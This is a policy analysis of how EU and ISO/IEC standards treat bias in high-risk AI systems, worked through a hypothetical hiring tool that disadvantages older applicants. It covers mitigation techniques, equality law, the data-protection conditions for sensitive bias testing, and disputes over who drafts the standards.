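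Selection rates can also mislead because of Simpson's paradox, which TR 24027 lists among the sources of data bias. Suppose the tool selects 60% of applicants for nursing jobs and 20% for office jobs, whatever their age. If 600 of the 800 younger people apply for nursing but only 25 of the 200 older people do, the overall selection rates are 50% for younger people and 25% for older people. The company should therefore compare the age groups within each type of job before it looks for a remedy, and also ask why so few older people applied for nursing.

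### Reducing bias in data and annotations

The outline separates reducing bias from reducing its impact. Reducing bias presumably means changing the data or labels, while reducing its impact means changing what the system does with them.

Collecting more data is the only treatment that adds information about the people concerned. It works when data about the group is scarce or comes from too few sources. It is slow, and it fails when the bias has another cause. If past recruiters turned away good older applicants, a model trained on thousands more of their decisions will learn the same bias.

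Reweighting takes fewer resources. It leaves the records unchanged but makes some count more during training. In a training set with the same proportions as the test, 46% of all applicants are qualified, so if age and qualification were unrelated, 92 of the 200 older people would be qualified instead of 60. One common scheme gives each of those 60 a weight of 92/60, or about 1.5, and reduces the weight of the unqualified older records to match. This removes the link between age and qualification from the weighted data. But the 60 records now count as much as 92 would, which magnifies anything unusual about them, and if the difference in qualifications is real, the model learns a false picture of the applicants. Up-sampling, which repeats records, and down-sampling, which drops them, have similar strengths and weaknesses.

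When the bias comes from the labels, relabelling addresses the cause. The company could ask a new panel to judge the CVs without seeing ages, but this takes a lot of expert time, employment dates reveal ages, and the panel may share the prejudice behind the original labels. Switching labels until the base rates match is worse, because the switched labels no longer reflect anyone's assessment of the candidates. TR 24027 warns that reducing one kind of bias, such as societal bias, can introduce or increase another, such as statistical bias.

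Deleting variables often fails to remove bias because other variables can act as proxies. Without an applicant's age, a model can still use the year of graduation, and without that, the length of the applicant's career. Length of career may also be relevant to the job. ISO/IEC's final draft sensibly tells organisations to analyse such variables before discarding them.

### Reducing the impact of what remains

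The company can change the model instead of repairing the data. The final draft includes a training objective that rewards both accuracy and a good score on a chosen bias measure. It also includes adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to infer each person's group from the first model's predictions, and the first is trained to make that harder. These methods can act on combinations of variables that no engineer would spot. But they optimise the measure the company picked, sometimes making others worse, and a gap that closes on the training data may reopen on new applicants. The draft recommends suites of metrics, partly to prevent gaming.

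Changing the threshold, the score above which the tool selects someone, requires no retraining. If 12 of the next 26 older applicants by score are qualified, a lower threshold for older applicants could raise the number of qualified people selected from 36 to 48, and the number of unqualified people from 14 to 28. It could not produce the table's equal-precision result, because lowering a threshold only adds people and the tool has already selected 14 who are unqualified. That result would need a model that ranks older applicants better. Separate thresholds also require the company to know each applicant's age when it decides, and to treat people with the same score differently, which may itself be unlawful. One lower threshold for everybody avoids both problems but lengthens the whole shortlist.

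prEN 18283 states that raising thresholds tends to give more people a positive outcome. This is true for a credit-risk score, where a high number is bad, but raising the threshold for a suitability score tends to give fewer people a positive outcome.

I expect the order of work to matter more for this company than the choice of any single technique. I would check the labels first, then collect missing data, and adjust thresholds last, because an adjustment fitted to bad labels leaves the error in place and makes it look deliberate.

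### Feedback loops and checks after release

A gap like this one can start the feedback loop addressed in Article 10(2)(f). In the test, older people make up 13% of the qualified applicants (60 of 460) but 10% of the qualified applicants the tool selects (36 of 356). A model trained next year on the people hired would therefore learn from data that underrepresents qualified older people. That data would not show that the tool had wrongly rejected 24 of them.

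This also limits what anyone can check after release. The company can still count selection rates and partly assess precision from interviews, but it cannot calculate a true-positive rate without knowing how many of the rejected applicants were qualified. It could have people assess a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the tool's scores. That costs money every year, but it is the only one of these checks that could find the missing 24.

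ISO/IEC's final draft requires an organisation to document how it will ensure its treatments keep working, and to set criteria for repeating all its verification. It suggests monitoring for bias in operation, alerts when inputs fall outside what the tests covered, a way for users to report problems, and redress for the people affected. The organisation may need to do a full reassessment if the system is used in a new country or for a new kind of job, or if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes over time, which is called drift. The draft notes that treatments can also fail or make matters worse. For example, a threshold the company set for this year's older applicants may be wrong for next year's.

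### Generative systems

The four rates can only be calculated for decisions that someone can mark right or wrong. They still apply when a language model sorts applicants into "interview" and "reject". But if the model writes a paragraph about each applicant for a recruiter to read, somebody must first decide what counts as a biased paragraph. The model might call younger people "ambitious" and older people "reliable" without stating anything false.

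TS 12791 expressly excludes tasks other than classification and regression, but its final draft has one sentence on testing generative systems. That sentence recommends benchmarks, prompts that switch a person's demographic group, and prompts with little context, such as the single word "leader". The draft also lists some controls for pre-trained models, including output filters and standing instructions to avoid stereotypes. It sets no threshold for unacceptable bias for these tests or controls.

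The benchmarks named in prEN 18283 include BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it, and Winogender, which tests whether a model links occupations to a gender. Both are in English, and their results show little about bias in a tool that summarises Finnish nurses' CVs. A test closer to that task is to submit the same CV with a graduation year of 1985 and then 2010, and compare the summaries. But a 2010 degree is implausible on a CV with forty years of experience. A fair test has to change the whole career to match, and then the two applicants no longer have the same qualifications.

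The published scope of prEN 18283 is not limited to classification and regression, but the June 2025 outline has no heading for generated text. ETUC reported in February 2026 that ISO/IEC had approved a project (26200) on evaluating large language models, with bias mitigation among its subjects. The project had only just begun, and its planned scope ranges from security to healthcare and finance.

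## Disputes over what bias measures should require

### Whose view of bias counts

A hospital group that buys the applicant tool might want nurses with recent qualifications, and the provider might write that preference into the specification. Older nurses would then lose out because the tool works as designed. Under prEN 18283, whether bias is unwanted depends on the provider's and deployer's specification, so on a plain reading the standard does not cover this skew. Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to look for bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and it makes no exception for intended bias.

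There are still good reasons to start from the specification. Many useful criteria affect groups differently. A lifting test for ambulance crews will pass more men than women, and no statistic can show whether that difference comes from a fault in the test or a sensible requirement of the job. People who know what the system is for can judge that better. A written specification gives an inspector something definite to compare the system with. Article 10 also depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines.

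The weakness is that the company that writes the specification also profits from it. Applicants have no say in the definition. It is also unclear what happens when the provider and deployer disagree, for instance if the hospital wants an age skew and the provider does not. The European Parliament and Council accept in the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 that deployers' actions can also cause harmful biases.

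ETUC's summary of the scope adds the words "within the framework of the AI Act". They might limit the specification itself, so that a provider can "intend" only what the Act permits. The hospital's preference for recent qualifications would then still count as unwanted if it led to unlawful discrimination. But the words might only mean that the standard deals with systems the Act regulates, which would not close the gap. They might even narrow the scope to biases that are both unintended and relevant to the Act, which would exclude the hospital's preference however much harm it did.

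So the phrase does not close the gap by itself. A clause in the body of the standard could close it by requiring providers to check the specification against Article 10(2)(f) before measuring anything against the specification. No public document shows whether the draft has such a clause.

The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems, as a basis for the Act's quality management requirement and found it unsuitable. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), addressed to a group that campaigns on corporate lobbying, explains that ISO uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, whereas the Act uses it to mean risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. A definition of bias that depends on what the organisation wants is open to the same objection.

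### Whether a standard can settle discrimination

Discrimination can be unlawful under EU equality law even if nobody intended harm. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking criterion that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Direct discrimination by ethnic origin is almost never lawful, but employers can sometimes justify treating people differently because of their age.

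The Court of Justice applied these rules in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity supplier had put its meters six to seven metres up in a district where most residents were Roma, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said it wanted to stop tampering. The court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the supplier had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. Otherwise it was indirect discrimination, unless the supplier had no less restrictive way to protect the network and the disadvantage to residents was proportionate. The court added that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or obvious.

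A model that uses postcodes can raise the same issues, and a bias measure resolves few of them. In the company's test, the tool selected 50% of younger applicants and 25% of older ones. If the preference for recent qualifications causes that gap, the company has to justify the preference. Recent training may matter a great deal in intensive care but hardly at all at a reception desk, so the same selection rates could be lawful for one vacancy and unlawful for another. Even in intensive care, a short skills test might protect patients equally well while excluding fewer older nurses, and the preference would then be unnecessary.

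In *Standardised bias?*, the academics Peter Davis and Rebecca Schmidt argue that the Act leaves hard normative questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. The drafters may produce a standard too vague to guide anyone, or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and social values. They arguably lack the legitimacy to answer the normative questions themselves, but stakeholders may never agree on the answers. Davis and Schmidt grant that European drafters have one advantage over ISO, because EU fundamental rights law guides them and they don't need worldwide consensus.

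*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer organisation BEUC, called for laws substantive enough to leave the standards bodies little discretion. The call came late for Article 10, since the EU institutions had reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* recounts. The same article points out that harmonised standards had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights, so the drafters had no precedent to follow.

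Numerical thresholds would at least remove the vagueness. A small company would know what to aim for, and a provider could no longer pick the measure that makes its tool look best and then set its own limit. US federal hiring guidelines have included such a threshold since 1978. Under this "four-fifths rule", a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

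The company's tool fails that test because it selects 25% of older applicants, half the 50% rate for younger ones. The corrected version, which gives both age groups the same error rates, also fails because it selects 38% of older applicants, or 76% of the younger group's rate. A European standard that copied the rule would flag a tool that treats equally qualified people alike, and it would pass a tool that used ethnic origin directly as long as the groups' selection rates were equal.

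Alternatively, the standard could specify how to choose the groups, how to calculate each rate and its margin of error, when to set the acceptable gap, and what reasons to record. An authority or court could then assess the justification alongside the figures. However, a company could abuse this approach by keeping impeccable records for a bad tool.

In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the European Commission described the checklist it will use to review the standards. Some criteria favour a procedural standard, since standards should avoid interpreting legal requirements and a numerical limit for unlawful discrimination would interpret them. Other criteria count against a procedural standard, since standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices, their tests should be reproducible, and their requirements should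 concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. When about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts in February 2025, the level of detail in the technical requirements was among the main problems they found.

The drafters could satisfy most of these criteria by specifying how to calculate the measures without setting a limit on the gap between groups. Every provider would then calculate and report, say, selection rates and true-positive rates for each group in the same way, and would have to give reasons for any remaining gap. No general standard can tell the company whether its gap is lawful, because that depends on the job and on what else the company could have done.

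### Sensitive data for bias tests

The company can compare age groups under the ordinary data protection rules, because age, like sex, is not a special category of personal data. Ethnic origin is a special category, as are health, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, sexual orientation and some others. But the company has to know which applicants are Roma to find out how often the tool misses qualified Roma applicants. Guessing from surnames does not avoid the special-category rules, because the Court of Justice held in a 2022 case from Lithuania that they also cover data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait.

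Article 10(5) of the original Act therefore gave providers of high-risk systems an exceptional permission, now in Article 4a, to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the provider must meet six conditions on top of general data protection law:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. The company could submit invented CVs with different surnames, but these would show only how the tool reacts to names. Real Roma applicants may also differ in postcode, schooling and work history.
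- (b) The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation. The company might store ethnic origin in a separate file under code numbers.
- (c) Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the provider controls and documents that access.
- (d) No other party receives the data or has access to them.
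- (e) The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- (f) The provider's processing records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not do.

These conditions address the serious risk that a file linking thousands of job applicants to their ethnic origin could leak, or that an employer could use it to discriminate. But some of the conditions also make testing harder. On a strict reading, condition (d) prevents an independent auditor from rerunning the analysis. Condition (e) means that next year's check needs newly collected data, although the company could presumably keep totals that identify nobody.

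Measuring bias against a small group also requires a large test. Suppose that 5% of applicants are Roma and that 30% of those are qualified. A test on 1,000 applicants would then include only 15 qualified Roma applicants. If their measured true-positive rate were 60%, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points, so the test would miss all but the largest gaps. To reduce the margin to about 12 points, the company would need 60 qualified Roma applicants. It would have to ask 4,000 applicants about their ethnic origin to find them, and more if some declined to answer. A provider that takes "strictly necessary" to mean "as few records as possible" may therefore collect sensitive data from too few people to show whether its system is biased.

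In June 2025 the drafters were leaving this permission out of their work. Davenport said this was because Article 10(5) was a conditional permission and not a requirement, and because the committee had neither earlier work to build on nor the specific knowledge needed. In particular, nobody knew how to standardise "strictly necessary" or "cannot be effectively fulfilled".

The first reason is sound, because a presumption of conformity concerns requirements, and using a permission is optional. The second is less convincing. Without defining "strictly necessary", a standard could still set out how to calculate the smallest sample that would reveal a gap of a given size, and how to check whether synthetic data give the same result as real data. A provider could then include both results in the records required under condition (f). Without that guidance, each provider has to work out its own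 case for collecting the data, and a cautious legal department may decide that it is safest not to test for ethnic bias at all.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 kept the six conditions but let more organisations use the permission. The Commission had proposed opening it to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, "with the appropriate safeguards", according to a summary from the Council of the EU. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor responded in January 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, recommended that processing under the permission remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

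The adopted text largely follows that advice. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other systems and models, may now process special categories of data for bias work, but only where strictly necessary and under all six conditions. The scope is the weakest point, because the provision covers any AI system or model and is limited only by the kind of bias, which it describes in the same terms as Article 10(2)(f). The European Parliament and Council justify the extension with the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences, where bias can exclude whole groups from a public service.

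For the company, the extension eases the difficulty with condition (d). The hospital group can now test the tool on its own applicants and send the provider only the totals. Article 4a states that the wider permission creates no obligation to look for bias, so a deployer can choose not to test. Providers of high-risk systems will still have their duty under Article 10(2)(f) and (g). According to the recitals, the permission should apply before that duty does, so that providers can lawfully start testing while they prepare.

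### Who writes the standards

The members of JTC 21 make these choices, and the public cannot look up whom they work for. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 participants, of whom more than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. In a January 2025 reply to the group that repeated these figures, the European Commission said the full list had more than 200 names but acknowledged that industry was still in the majority.

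A year later, however, the European Commission said a survey launched by JTC 21 in March 2025 showed that most of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public bodies or universities rather than industry. ETUC, which leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, reports 146 responses from 195 eligible participants but warns that the sample may not be representative.

That caution is justified, because neither source shows who has the majority. If 74 of the 146 respondents, a bare majority, came from outside industry, the outside share among all 195 people could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on who the other 49 were. The two counts also use different categories, so a self-employed consultant with corporate clients could be a "consultancy" in CEO's figures and an "independent" in the survey.

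Headcounts are also a poor guide to influence. National bodies vote on drafts, and a few people who attend every meeting can shape a text more than many who rarely turn up. For the standards on data and bias, the public record points more to a shortage of people than to too many lobbyists. The working group's convenor, an academic at the University of Bath, was still appealing for contributors in mid-2025. But a shortage favours organisations that can pay staff to attend. The European Commission tries to offset this with grants. ETUC receives on average €366,000 a year and the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million, although this has to cover all their standards work, not only AI.

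Some specialists in discrimination do take part. Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, and Algorithm Audit are active in JTC 21. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has contributed research. ETUC reports that in February 2026 the agency and ANEC presented the agency's study of high-risk AI, which draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts in fields such as employment and public benefits. Such studies could show the drafters which harms providers' specifications tend to overlook, but contributing research does not give an organisation a vote.

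CEO complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the Court of Justice has held, and that the public should therefore know who writes them and whom those people represent. It wanted the standards bodies to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, with public minutes, published affiliations and balanced membership.

The European Ombudsman opened the inquiry in September 2025 with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how far to protect fundamental rights. She also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of the standards, which seemed difficult to reconcile with recent case law.

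In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it has a "central role", and seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. But it maintained that it is not allowed to interfere in the technical content. It rejected the expert-group rules because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider, and much of the expertise needed for drafting. It also pointed to other safeguards, namely that any stakeholder can comment in the public enquiry, and that member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

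The argument about expertise is strong against excluding industry but weak against publishing a list of employers, which would exclude nobody. The Commission's other grounds for secrecy are personal data protection, copyright and the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their documents. The Commission also admitted that its own officials cannot see the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. Monitoring the balance of interests is difficult without that information. The public enquiry is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a draft that wins its vote can now go to publication before the committee has dealt with the comments.

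The law on disclosure is unsettled. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards. The Commission infers that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes and agendas, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. The European Ombudsman noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had taken no position on these documents or on lists of participants.

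The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, and is working to involve more of civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions. These do not bind the Commission, which had told her in February that the bodies' rules of procedure are their own internal matter.
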